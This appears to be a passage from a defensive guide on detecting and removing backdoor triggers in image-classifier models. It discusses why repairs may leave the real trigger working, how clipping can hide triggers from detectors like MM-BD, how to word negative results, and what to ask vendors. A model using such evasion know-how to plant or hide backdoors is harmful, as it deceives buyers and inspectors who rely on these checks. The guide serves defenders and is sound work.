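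The researchers could measure what remained because they had the triggers. An inspector has only the recovered trigger, which may differ from the real one, so a repaired model can pass a test with the recovered trigger while the real one still works. Running MM-BD again may not help either, because clipping limits the large activations that are likely to produce a large margin, and so might hide a chessboard trigger from the detector without disabling the trigger. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

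### Wording a negative result

"The model has no backdoor" is never a justified conclusion from these tests. "We found no backdoor" is true but tells the reader little. The statement becomes useful when it includes what the search could have found. With invented figures, it might read:

> We searched this model file for patches of up to 5 by 5 pixels and for faint added perturbations, trying every class as the target with ten random starts each, and found nothing suspicious. To test the search, we had planted such triggers in 20 models of the same design by altering 0.5% of their training images. The search detected 17 of the 20 and wrongly flagged 2 of 40 clean models. We did not test for warps, colour filters or triggers that work on only one source class.

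The detection rate determines how much a pass lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor. If 1% of models have backdoors, and MM-BD finds 91.3% of them and wrongly flags 11.3% of clean models, about 0.1% of the models that pass have one. But that only holds for backdoors like those in the test. Yang and colleagues found that MM-BD detected no quantisation backdoors at low poisoning rates, so for those the figure would stay at about 1%.

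Even after a negative result, a small patch may still fool the model, since Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in every model they examined. For important uses, Reese and colleagues recommend inspecting the model, checking where it and its data came from, filtering its inputs and monitoring it in use.

### Judging a vendor's claim

Most claims about inspected models leave out something the buyer needs to know.

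| Claim | What to ask |
|---|---|
| "The model passed Neural Cleanse." | Which settings, clean images and number of random starts did you use? Did you inspect the exact file we are getting? |
| "Our scanner handles BadNets and blended triggers." | What did the test triggers look like? How many training images did you alter, and from how many source classes? |
| "It finds 98% of backdoors." | How many clean models did it flag, and out of how many? Did whoever set the threshold know which models had backdoors? |
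| "It works for any embedding." | Which triggers did it miss? Has anyone outside your company repeated the tests? |
| "We removed the backdoor." | Which triggers did you use to check the repair? How much accuracy did the model lose? |

The buyer can also ask for the training data. If an outsider poisoned it, the altered images should still be there, and if a detector has flagged one class, the buyer can narrow the search to images with that label. But a vendor that planted the backdoor can hand over a clean copy of the data.
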